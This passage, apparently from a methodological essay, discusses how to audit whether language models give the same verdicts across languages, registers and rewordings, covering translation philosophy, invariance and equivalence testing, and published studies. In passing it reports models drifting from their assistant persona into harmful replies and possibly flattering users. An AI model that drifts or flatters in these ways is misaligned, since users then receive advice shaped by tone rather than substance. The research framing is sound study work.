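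### Whether two languages can express one belief

To compare beliefs across languages, an auditor has to know when a Hindi answer and a Russian answer mean the same thing. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that no fact about the world settles this. In his best-known example, explained in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs by. She writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" might mean "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits won't show which meaning is right, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts.

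The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied that she would first have to translate "is the same as", and the phrase she used might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". A "yes" would fit whether "gavagai" meant "rabbit" or "rabbit part".

Quine held that there is nothing more to meaning than what people can learn from observable behaviour, so if behaviour fits two translations, neither is uniquely correct. He thought two translators could agree on how to translate every sentence about what is in front of them and still attribute different theories to the speaker. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves room for rival theories in every science, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that more than one translation would still fit even after we had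 settled on a theory of the entire physical world.

If Quine is right, an auditor can't show that a model's Hindi and Russian answers share one uniquely correct meaning. But the argument applies equally to two people speaking English, and even to what a person means by her own words. Some philosophers think this consequence is absurd enough to discredit the argument. Quine himself accepted that translation works in practice, because a sensible translator assumes that the speaker sees the world much as the translator does, and so chooses "rabbit". *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high.

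An auditor can narrow the possible translations by checking whether the model makes the same choices and inferences in both languages. Suppose the model tells a founder in Hindi that her costs "need attention", which could be a polite warning or a minor note. The auditor can ask in both Hindi and Russian how gaining a thousand customers would affect her savings, whether she should pay a supplier's deposit today, and whether the advice would change if she spent $35 to win each customer instead of $60, turning a $20 loss into a $5 profit. The more the answers match, the harder it is to read the Hindi verdict as milder than the Russian one. Questions answered with a number or a choice are especially useful because they leave less to translate.

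Quine would point out that some rival translations will fit the answers to any set of questions, but the founder has little reason to care about a rival that predicts the same advice in every situation the auditor can devise. This indeterminacy is a bigger problem for values, because a questioner can't point to respect or count it. A model's answers in two languages could agree on every sum and still differ about what respect for the founder requires. An auditor would have to compare what the model does in each language for the sake of respect, such as whether it gives her bad news she hasn't asked for.

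### One character or many

Some researchers doubt that a chat model has a lasting point of view. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe it as playing a part. A model trained to continue text responds as a plausible character in the conversation would, and its training text includes a vast range of characters from novels, screenplays and interviews. The tone and subject of the conversation help determine which character it plays.

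Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to a player in a game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks with it. A model may not have chosen anything, and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. They argue that a model similarly maintains many possible characters rather than settling on one, and the conversation gradually narrows them down. They conclude that it is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath.

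On this view, a change of register could change the substance of an answer as well as its wording. The model might play a hard-headed consultant when a founder writes like an investor, but a loyal friend who calls the plan wonderful when the founder sounds upset. Each character could be consistent, and neither would contradict the model's own view, because it would have none.

Shanahan and colleagues, though, were mainly describing models before fine-tuning. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe a newer view, in which a fine-tuned model by default predicts what one character, a helpful assistant, would do. Philosophers still disagree about how the model relates to the character. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) distinguishes three positions: the model has the character's mental states, it simulates the character, or it generates the character as an author generates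 a fictional one. The paper defends the third. An auditor doesn't have to choose among them, because even a fictional character can be predictable if the author keeps the character consistent.

Researchers can test how stable a model's default character is. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The main difference among the roles was, roughly, how much they resembled the default assistant, which the researchers used as a scale to track a model during a conversation. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and other well-defined tasks. They reliably moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings, and some began to give harmful or bizarre replies. Lu and colleagues conclude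 that fine-tuning "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

These results give the sceptics some support, especially since a model is likely to soften its tone with an emotional user. But the scale doesn't measure verdicts, and a model could move some way along it and still advise against the losing plan. Emotional conversations differ from coding sessions in both subject and register, so the results don't show how much of the drift came from register alone. All three models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

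The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any mind persists even through a single conversation, because he thinks little besides the transcript connects one step of a model's processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward internal information from earlier text. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B has processed 101 fragments of text and predicts the next, it can draw on 64,000 separate links to the earlier ones. If they are right, a model could hold a belief throughout a conversation, as well as have a record of stating it.

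Separate conversations usually have no such links. The Hindi and Russian founders used the same model, but nothing from either conversation was available in the other. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to an entity that belongs to a single thread of conversation. On his view, the founders spoke to two such entities, and the auditor is asking whether those entities agree.

A model's answers may differ even when the language stays the same. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times from scratch, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A difference between one Hindi conversation and one Russian conversation might therefore have nothing to do with language, since two Hindi conversations could differ just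 as much.

The most useful claim for an audit is that a model in its default character reaches the same commitments in separate conversations, across languages and registers. A developer can act on this claim by retraining the model. The table shows how to interpret three kinds of evidence for the claim under each view.

| View | The answer stays the same when the wording or language changes | Choices and inferences agree in new cases | One internal state lies behind the answers |
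|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Shows part of the pattern | Decisive, if the cases cover speech, advice and action | Unnecessary |
| Interpretation | Helpful, but a wish to please might explain it | Decisive, if one set of beliefs and desires predicts them | Unnecessary |
| Representational | Weak evidence, because separate states could agree | Stronger evidence, but still indirect | Decisive, if editing the state changes the answers in every language and register |
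| Role-play | Shows that the model played similar characters | Shows a stable character, if it also lasts through emotional conversations | May explain how the model produces the character, but doesn't show that the model itself believes anything |

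## How to design a test that could show sameness

To report that a model keeps its commitments across languages and registers, an auditor needs a test with three possible results: the answers are the same for practical purposes, they differ, or there is too little evidence to tell. Many tests can only detect differences, so auditors may be tempted to treat a failure to detect one as proof of sameness.

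An *invariance test* changes only what should not affect the answer. For the dog-food plan, an auditor could ask "Should she wait before launching?" first casually and then formally, and check whether the model answers "yes" both times. A single pair of answers proves little, though, because models sometimes answer the same question differently for no apparent reason, and the casual question may contain a hint that the formal one lacks.

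### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor can reword the question to test whether the model's verdict depends on how the user writes, or translate it to test whether the verdict holds in another language. The auditor can also instruct or fine-tune the model to sound brisk or gentle, to test whether the verdict stays the same when the model's own style changes.

A model usually replies in the language of the question, so switching the question from English to Hindi also changes the manner of the answer. An auditor can separate the effects of question language and answer language by testing all four combinations. If the verdict softens whenever the model writes in Hindi, even in reply to an English question, the cause is probably how it writes Hindi rather than how it reads it.

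Instructions about style can also ask for different content. "Use short sentences and skip the pleasantries" concerns only delivery, but "be brutally honest" invites a harsher verdict. If the model then gives one, it may be following the instruction rather than showing different values.

The order of answer options can also change a model's answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of models with seven kinds of harmless change, including synonyms, spelling mistakes and reordered answer options. On questions about values and opinions, models gave the same answer 89% of the time on average when the question was paraphrased, but only 33% of the time when the options were reordered. An auditor who offers a choice between "wait" and "launch" should therefore put each option first half the time in every register.

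### Choosing and checking the questions

The questions should include close decisions as well as obvious ones. If every plan in the test would lose a lot of money, the model can advise waiting every time, and the auditor won't learn whether a gentle tone would change its advice when the decision is closer.

Half the questions should express the value through a "yes" and half through a "no", because some models lean towards one word whatever the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leanings in current models, some towards "yes" and others towards "no". In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 56 models, and five chose the same number for every item. Across the five personality traits, a general leaning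 towards one end of the scale accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, but 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

Meyer and colleagues separate that leaning from the trait with two simple formulas:

trait = midpoint + (average on direct items − average on reversed items) / 2

leaning = (average on direct items + average on reversed items) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model rates its agreement from 1 to 5. It gives 4 to both "Founders should hear bad news plainly" and "It is kinder to keep bad news from founders". The formulas put its view of candour at 3, which is neutral, and its leaning towards agreement at 1 point. If both ratings rise to 5 in a friendlier register, the model has become more agreeable, but its view of candour is still neutral. An auditor who had used only the first statement would have reported a stronger commitment to candour.

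People then have to check that the changes did not alter the content. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a model rewrite posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts. Both judged that every post kept its central conflict, and 94% passed all five checks. For translations, reviewers have to be fluent in both languages. All reviewers should finish before anyone sees the model's answers, because it is easy to find a difference in meaning once you know that the verdict changed.

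Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) concede in *The Unsampled Truth* that nobody can fully verify that the paper's rewordings mean the same thing. They add that researchers would learn nothing about a model's sensitivity to wording from versions it couldn't distinguish at all. So each register still needs several versions of every question.

### Repeating the question and scoring the answers

A model's *noise floor* is how often its answer changes when it is given the same prompt again. An auditor measures this by repeating each version of the prompt in fresh conversations, since a model that can see its earlier answer may stick to it.

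Most models have a temperature setting that controls how much chance affects their choice of words. Setting it to zero makes the model pick the most likely word each time, but its answers can still vary between runs. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. A low temperature can also hide differences between registers. If a model has a 90% chance of saying "yes" in one register and a 55% chance in another, at a low temperature it may say "yes" every time in both. The auditor should therefore use the settings that users get.

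The next step is to reduce each answer to a position, such as "wait", "launch" or "no clear advice". This removes differences in phrasing from the comparison, but it also removes differences in strength, which need a separate score. Coarse positions are also easier for raters to agree on. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort free-form replies into five verdicts, the two raters agreed on 66% of the replies, compared with 89% when they only had to say whether the reply blamed the writer.

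The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the position changes after a change of wording or language:

flip rate = pairs of answers that differ / all pairs

To measure consistency over many answers, Kamal and colleagues use the share of the most common answer:

share = max *n*(*y*) / *N*

Here *n*(*y*) is the number of times the model gives answer *y*, and *N* is the total number of answers. A share of 1 means that the model always answers alike. *Shannon entropy* also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread:

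*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

In this formula, *p*(*y*) is the proportion of answers that are *y*, and the sum is over all possible answers. Entropy is 0 bits when every answer is the same. It is highest when all the options are equally common, at 1 bit for two options, 1.585 for three and 2.322 for five. Suppose two models each give their most common answer 60% of the time. The first gives the same alternative the rest of the time and has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while the second splits the remaining 40% evenly among four alternatives and has an entropy of 1.77 bits.

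High consistency within each language isn't enough to show sameness across languages. A model that always outputs "wait" in English and "launch" in Hindi has an entropy of 0 in each language but a flip rate of 100% between them.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks "Should she wait before launching?" 20 times in a casual register and 20 times in a formal one. The model answers "yes" to 18 of the casual versions and 15 of the formal ones.

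| | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Share of the most common answer | 90% | 75% |
| Entropy | 0.47 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Chance that two answers in this register differ | 18% | 37.5% |

Suppose the auditor draws one answer at random from each register. The chance of a casual "yes" and a formal "no" is 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%. The chance of a casual "no" and a formal "yes" is 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%. So the answers differ 30% of the time. But if the observed rates are the true ones, two answers from the same register also differ 27.75% of the time on average, so the change of register adds only 2.25 percentage points.

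For yes/no answers, this excess always equals the squared difference between the two rates of "yes":

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.75, the difference is 0.15 and its square is 0.0225, so squaring makes a worrying shift look tiny. If these rates are accurate, 15 fewer founders in every 100 would get the warning when they write formally, so the auditor should report both rates alongside the excess.

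The result also depends on how the auditor calculates the flip rate. The most common answer is "yes" in both registers, so comparing only the most common answers gives a flip rate of zero. Comparing single answers gives 30%.

The flip rate and the noise floor have to use the same calculation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare one new verdict with the most common of three earlier ones, but count a model as disagreeing with itself if any of three runs differs. A model that gives one verdict 95% of the time and another 5% of the time would count as disagreeing with itself in about 14% of cases. A new run would differ from the most common verdict in only about 6%, so the higher noise floor could hide a real effect.

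*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It tests how reliably three models can issue commands to other software, and reports that harmless rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the same request. However, the paper appears to divide the spread of results on single tasks by the spread of averages over 150 tasks, which would greatly inflate the ratio. Its figures imply that 0.3% to 4.4% of results changed between any two wordings, while at most 2.7% of tasks ever changed result across repeats of the same request.

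Their data show why an auditor shouldn't rely on averages. The models' overall scores barely moved when the wording changed, although some tasks went from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Similarly, a formal register could make a model more cautious about one plan and less cautious about another, leaving its average unchanged. The auditor has to calculate the excess for each question before averaging.

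Repeating one request doesn't show how often an edit of any kind would change the model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. A simple paraphrase changed the answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone isn't evidence of gender bias. An auditor who suspects that a consoling tone alters verdicts should likewise compare the consoling version with neutral rewordings that change about as many words.

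### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test on the 18 and 15 "yes" answers finds no significant difference between the registers. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that this can happen because any difference is too small to matter or because there is too little data to detect a difference that matters.

There are too few data here to tell whether a formal register changes how often the warning appears. The warning was 15 points rarer in the formal register, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 4 points more common to about 34 points rarer.

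*Equivalence testing* puts the burden of proof on the claim of sameness. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and then tries to rule out anything larger in either direction. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the standard 5% level, the answers pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. With a margin of 10 points either way, the interval from −4 to +34 fails because it extends past +10.

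Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives an approximate formula for the number of observations needed in each group. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true rates are identical, it becomes:

runs per register = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / (margin / standard deviation)²

If 90% of the model's answers are "yes" in both registers, the standard deviation of a single answer is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. A margin of 0.1 then requires about 155 runs per register, nearly eight times as many as in the example. If both rates were 50%, the auditor would need about 429 runs per register at the same margin. With rates of 90% and a margin of 0.05, the auditor would need about 617.

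Those runs would establish sameness only for one question about one plan. Didenko and colleagues asked models about 225 scenarios, usually 30 times each at temperature zero. They warn against treating the 6,750 answers as independent, because the repeats were so alike that this would understate the uncertainty by a factor of about 5.5. To generalise about candour, an auditor needs to ask many different questions and count each question as one case.

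The right margin depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. Twelve models passed, although four had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages. A 10-point margin may be fine for puzzles, but for the dog-food seller it would allow nearly one founder in ten to miss a warning because of how she wrote. The auditor should choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any difference will fit inside a margin chosen afterwards.

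### Comparing scores between languages

Many audits use ratings instead of yes/no answers. Suppose a model rates business plans from 1 to 5 in Hindi and Russian, and the Hindi ratings are higher. Its assessment of the plans may be more favorable in Hindi, or it may give higher numbers for the same assessment.

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, deals with this through *measurement invariance*. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, set out the standard model, in which each answer depends on something that nobody can observe directly:

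*y* = *ν* + *λf* + *ε*

In a human survey, *f* is the strength of a person's value, and the factor model requires that people differ in it. Asking one language model the same question repeatedly would produce mostly noise, but an auditor could adapt the method by asking it about many plans. Then *f* is how sound the language model judges a plan to be, and *y* is its rating on one question, such as how likely the business is to survive. The loading *λ* is how much the rating changes as the judgment improves, the intercept *ν* is the starting level for that question, and *ε* is noise.

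*Configural invariance* requires the same questions to measure the same underlying judgment in both languages, but it doesn't justify comparing scores. *Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings, so that the same change in judgment changes the ratings by the same amount in both languages. The auditor can then test whether adding a $20 loss makes the model's judgment of a plan less favorable by as much in Hindi as in Russian. *Scalar invariance* requires equal intercepts as well. The auditor needs all three to compare average scores and conclude that the model's judgment of the plans is more favorable in Hindi.

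Scalar invariance would fail if Hindi politeness raised the rating for "How promising is this plan?" but not the one for "How likely is she to lose money?" If politeness made every rating equally more favorable, though, an auditor couldn't statistically distinguish it from a higher opinion of the plan. The auditor therefore also needs some questions that the model has to answer with a sum of money, which leave less room for politeness.

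Human surveys often don't meet this standard. Zercher and colleagues examined six rounds of a survey in which 173,071 people in 15 countries answered questions about universalism, a value that includes equality and care for nature. Under the traditional test, they could compare averages for only 37 of the 90 combinations of country and round. A method that allows small differences in loadings and intercepts raised this to 73. Didenko and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether the standard is too strict.

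A good translation can pass at all three levels. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) reports acceptable results at each level for an English questionnaire and its Chinese version. But the respondents were human, and auditors can't assume the result carries over to models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which translating an item shifted models' scores by 5% to 20%.

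### Making sure the model could have failed

A model that answers "wait" to everything will pass any invariance test. Its flip rate and entropy are both zero, and extra runs only make the result look more certain. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that a method for scoring a model's values would be perfectly robust but meaningless if it gave every option equal probability.

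A *positive control* is a change of substance that should change the model's answer, which lets the auditor check that the test can detect such a change. For the dog-food plan, the auditor can lower the advertising cost to $35 per customer, which makes the plan profitable. If the model still advises waiting in 90% of its answers and gives no other good reason, it probably isn't using the figures, and the auditor can't infer anything about its judgment from its steadiness across registers.

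Schwager and colleagues made such a comparison in their study of 13 small models. They changed the personality they told each model to adopt, which should affect its answers to a personality test, and separately made harmless changes to the prompt. For many items, the harmless changes had the larger effect. Some of the smallest models hardly reacted to certain changes, which the researchers interpreted as a failure to process the text rather than as stability. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models, but the comparison would work on any model.

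The auditor should run the control in every register and language, because a model might respond to the advertising cost in formal English and ignore it when consoling someone in Hindi. The control should also include changes about as small as those the auditor hopes to catch. Most models would probably notice a $20 loss becoming a $5 profit, but a cost of $42, which means a loss of only $2 per customer, is a harder test.

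The statistical test also needs a control to show that it can reject a claim of sameness. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used a 5-point margin to compare systems that turn written instructions into workflows. With the same number of cases, one system passed as equivalent to the reference model and another failed.

If a model grades the answers, the auditor can test the grader on the two gentle replies to the dog-food seller, which offer the same praise but give opposite advice. A grader that gives both replies the same verdict is probably scoring their tone.

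## Experiments that reword the question in one language

Rewording a question within one language is the easiest invariance test to run, and researchers have tried it on many models since 2024. Some found that models' answers were about as consistent as people's, while others found that verdicts changed from one extreme to the other. Much of the disagreement arises because teams count different things as rewording, from a new opening phrase to a complete retelling of the story.

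### Survey questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached one of the more reassuring conclusions. They had GPT-4 write questions about controversial topics, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks, with several wordings of each question. For example, "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" was reworded as "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The resulting dataset, ValueConsistency, has about 3,800 questions on 180 topics, or just over 8,000 questions including translations.

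They scored inconsistency from 0, when all the answers agree, to about 0.46, when a model switches completely between support and opposition. For comparison, they recruited 165 people, of whom 81 answered every wording of a question and 84 answered several related questions on one topic. The larger models, which included Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were at least as consistent as the people on both tests. On related questions, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and the people averaged 0.29. Like the people, Llama 3 was more consistent on some topics than others, scoring about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

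The human group shows that perfect consistency is too much to expect. Someone can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal, so some of the variation between related questions is reasonable. But the two euthanasia questions differ by only a few words, much less than a brisk founder's message differs from a tearful one. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and the models were generally somewhat less consistent when they wrote freely. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

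Shen and colleagues reported less reassuring results in July 2025. They put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to open models from the Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used three prompt styles: a plain instruction, an instruction followed by the opening words of an answer, and an instruction with a worked example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the order of the option labels and replaced the letters with other labels, such as numbers.

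The researchers read each model's answer in three ways, using the probability of the option's letter, the likelihood of the full answer, or ten samples of generated text. All three gave unstable results, although the full-answer method was usually the most stable, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. For some models, more than half the answers changed depending on whether the researchers looked for the letter "A" with or without a space before it, a difference an auditor could easily mistake for a change in values.

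The researchers then checked whether the survey answers predicted how models rated specific actions. For example, a model that rates family as very important should favour taking in elderly in-laws over finding them a care home nearby. In most cases, the correlation between survey answers and action ratings was only 0.1 to 0.3, so the answers accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the ratings. If a commitment has to predict behaviour in new cases, these answers are weak evidence of one, even when they are consistent.

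### Everyday disputes, retold

In a March 2026 study, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested models on questions closer to the ones people bring to a chat model. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judge each one. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

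Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edited every post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as unusually warm weather. Two were what the researchers call point-of-view shifts. One kept the first person but dropped the forum's conventions, for example by replacing the acronym at the top of a post with "Am I at fault?" The other retold the story in the third person, about "the main person". The remaining six each added a line meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

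The table shows how often each kind of edit changed the verdict, and how often a model's verdict varied when it was given the original post three times.

| Model | Surface edits | Point-of-view shifts | Persuasive lines | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
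| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits did little more than rerunning the question would have done. This understates the edits' effect, because the paper's counting method inflates the last column. If a model alternates between two verdicts, a comparable figure would be one third to two thirds of the one shown, or at most 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 6.5% for Qwen. Surface edits therefore probably changed a few verdicts in every model except DeepSeek. The point-of-view shifts had a much larger effect whichever figure is used.

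Most of the instability was in cases without a clear culprit. Across all the edits, 54% of "no one at fault" verdicts changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. Of these changes, 58% reversed whether the narrator was to blame.

In one post, a man describes questioning his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. Across the whole collection, similar statements increased verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, whereas sycophantic models would have blamed the narrator less often.

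The researchers also changed how they asked for a verdict, using 100 unedited posts. Verdicts changed in 22.8% of cases when they asked for the explanation first, and in 22.5% when they moved the same instructions into the system prompt. They conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything in the story. But they chose these posts so that each of four verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict was by far the most stable. The sample therefore had a larger share of posts whose verdicts change easily, and the rates of change would probably have been lower on a typical set of posts.

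The largest change came when the models received only the post, with no instruction to judge it. The share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. On a larger sample that included edited posts, only 35.7% of cases received the same verdict under all three alternative ways of asking, which appear to include this one. The figure is low partly because free-form advice is hard to label. When the models had to give a verdict, about 65% of verdicts on unedited posts stayed the same across three formats.

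The free-form result may matter most to an auditor, because few people ask a chat model to choose from five labels. If a model blames the narrator when it has to choose a label but otherwise offers sympathy and practical advice, the advice may express the same judgment tactfully or leave it out. To find out which, an auditor would have to ask readers of the advice whether they think the model considers the narrator at fault.

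### Whether changing the narrator changes the evidence

Despite the name, most of the "point-of-view shift" effect appeared without any change of grammatical person. The original posts were already in the first person, and the version that kept the first person still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Most of the effect may have come from losing the forum's conventions, or from the judging instructions, which the researchers adapted to each format.

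A change from first to third person could also be a good reason to change a verdict. In a quarrel between a couple, the narrator is often the only witness and has an interest in looking good, so a careful reader discounts the account. A detached account seems to come from someone with nothing to gain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their retellings may alter how deliberate an action seems or how close the people seem to each other, both of which can matter morally. But the third-person version was the narrator's own story rewritten by a program, so it was no more reliable than the original.

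The direction of the changes helps somewhat to decide between these explanations. If models flatter the person asking, they should blame the narrator more often in the third person. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models given ambiguous social situations sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases. The difference is in the direction flattery would predict, but with so few cases it could easily be chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead found that verdicts moved away from blaming either party alone and towards blaming everyone or no one, which neither flattery nor distrust of the narrator obviously predicts.

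An auditor could separate the two explanations by adding a third version, written in the third person but labelled as the narrator's own account. If the models' verdicts depend on the source, this version should receive the same verdicts as the first-person one. If they depend on the voice, it should receive the same verdicts as the unlabelled third-person one.

The dog-food seller's case is less debatable. The plan loses $20 on every customer whether it is described as "my plan" or "her plan", and the seller's stake in the answer doesn't change that. If a model advised her to launch but advised against the same plan when someone else described it, an auditor could count that as a failure.

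The comparison also has to exclude the kindness people reasonably expect when they ask about themselves. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives a model grader instructions for this. The grader decides whether the replies to the first-person and third-person versions of a question assign fault for the act in the same way. It must not count opening sympathy, extra advice, tone or length as a difference. A reply that tells a woman her hurt is understandable before saying she was wrong to read her sister's messages therefore matches one that opens with the criticism.

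Hedging is also a poor indicator of a reply's verdict. In *What Did They Mean?*, 63 of 72 replies used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but based the whole answer on one interpretation. A grader that looked for such words would have marked these replies as uncertain, even though their advice didn't reflect that uncertainty.

### Unrelated stories and stated feelings

Other experiments keep the question the same but change the mood of what comes before it. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed a short story or a picture before a moral question. A story might describe a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, and the moral question was then about something that happened later. They collected 30 stories and 30 pictures, split evenly between positive, neutral and negative, and tested the stories on Gemma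 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1.

They measured changes in the probability of each answer, and even a large change, such as a fall from 95% to 65%, can leave the most likely answer the same. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, negative stories lowered Llama's probability of choosing the right action by about 30 points on average. Compared with neutral stories, negative ones lowered that probability by no more than 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from the presence of an unrelated story, not from its negative tone.

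Mood mattered more when the models judged other people's behaviour. Gemma's probability of calling an everyday action wrong was 53 points higher after a negative story than after a neutral one. On long Reddit posts, answers still changed, but the direction varied between models. The effects were smaller on GPT-4.1 than on the other three models, which are all very small by current standards.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and for Gemma and Llama it increased it. One possible explanation comes from Qwen's written reasoning, which treated an earlier bad experience with a roommate as a clue to what the user was likely to do next. Predicting how an irritated person would behave is different from judging what that person should do, so a model's prediction may provide little evidence about its values.

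In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 contested situations, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and had GPT-5.1 add phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to give the narrator an emotion. Seven models then rated how acceptable each action was on a scale from 1 to 7. Qwen 3 8B's ratings changed the most, rising by 1.21 points with positive emotions and falling by 1.15 with negative ones. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by less than a quarter of a point.

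Some of these shifts may be sensible. A narrator's remorse tended to make an action more acceptable, as it might for a human judge, because it suggests that they recognise the harm. A stated feeling is information about the narrator, so an auditor can't treat it as just style.

A second experiment partly avoids this problem. It used 1,008 claims in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, a woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. All four claims received the same emotion, so the emotion alone gave little reason to prefer the unreasonable pair. But negative emotions reversed the ranking in 20% of groups for Llama 3.1 8B and 19% for Qwen 3 8B. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were 3% and 4%, low enough that an auditor would need repeated runs to distinguish them from noise.

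Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the contested situations. On average, both kinds of emotion made the actions slightly more acceptable to the raters. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' bias, but four raters are too few to establish that. Each rater also rated all three versions of every situation and may have tried to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version separately.

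Sensitivity to context is not a fault in itself. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed details that do bear on a decision, for instance by replacing strangers with the user's family or spelling out the lives that breaking a rule would save. Most of their 22 models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, answers moved in the same direction.

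Shaw and colleagues used the same collection of dilemmas, and their unrelated stories shifted answers to the ambiguous ones by 10 to 21 points on average. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Shaw and colleagues ignored the direction of each shift, while Sauter and Schirmer let opposite shifts cancel out. Testing both kinds of change on the same model, with the same measure, would show whether a threatened family affects its judgment more than a bad smell does.

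### Dialect

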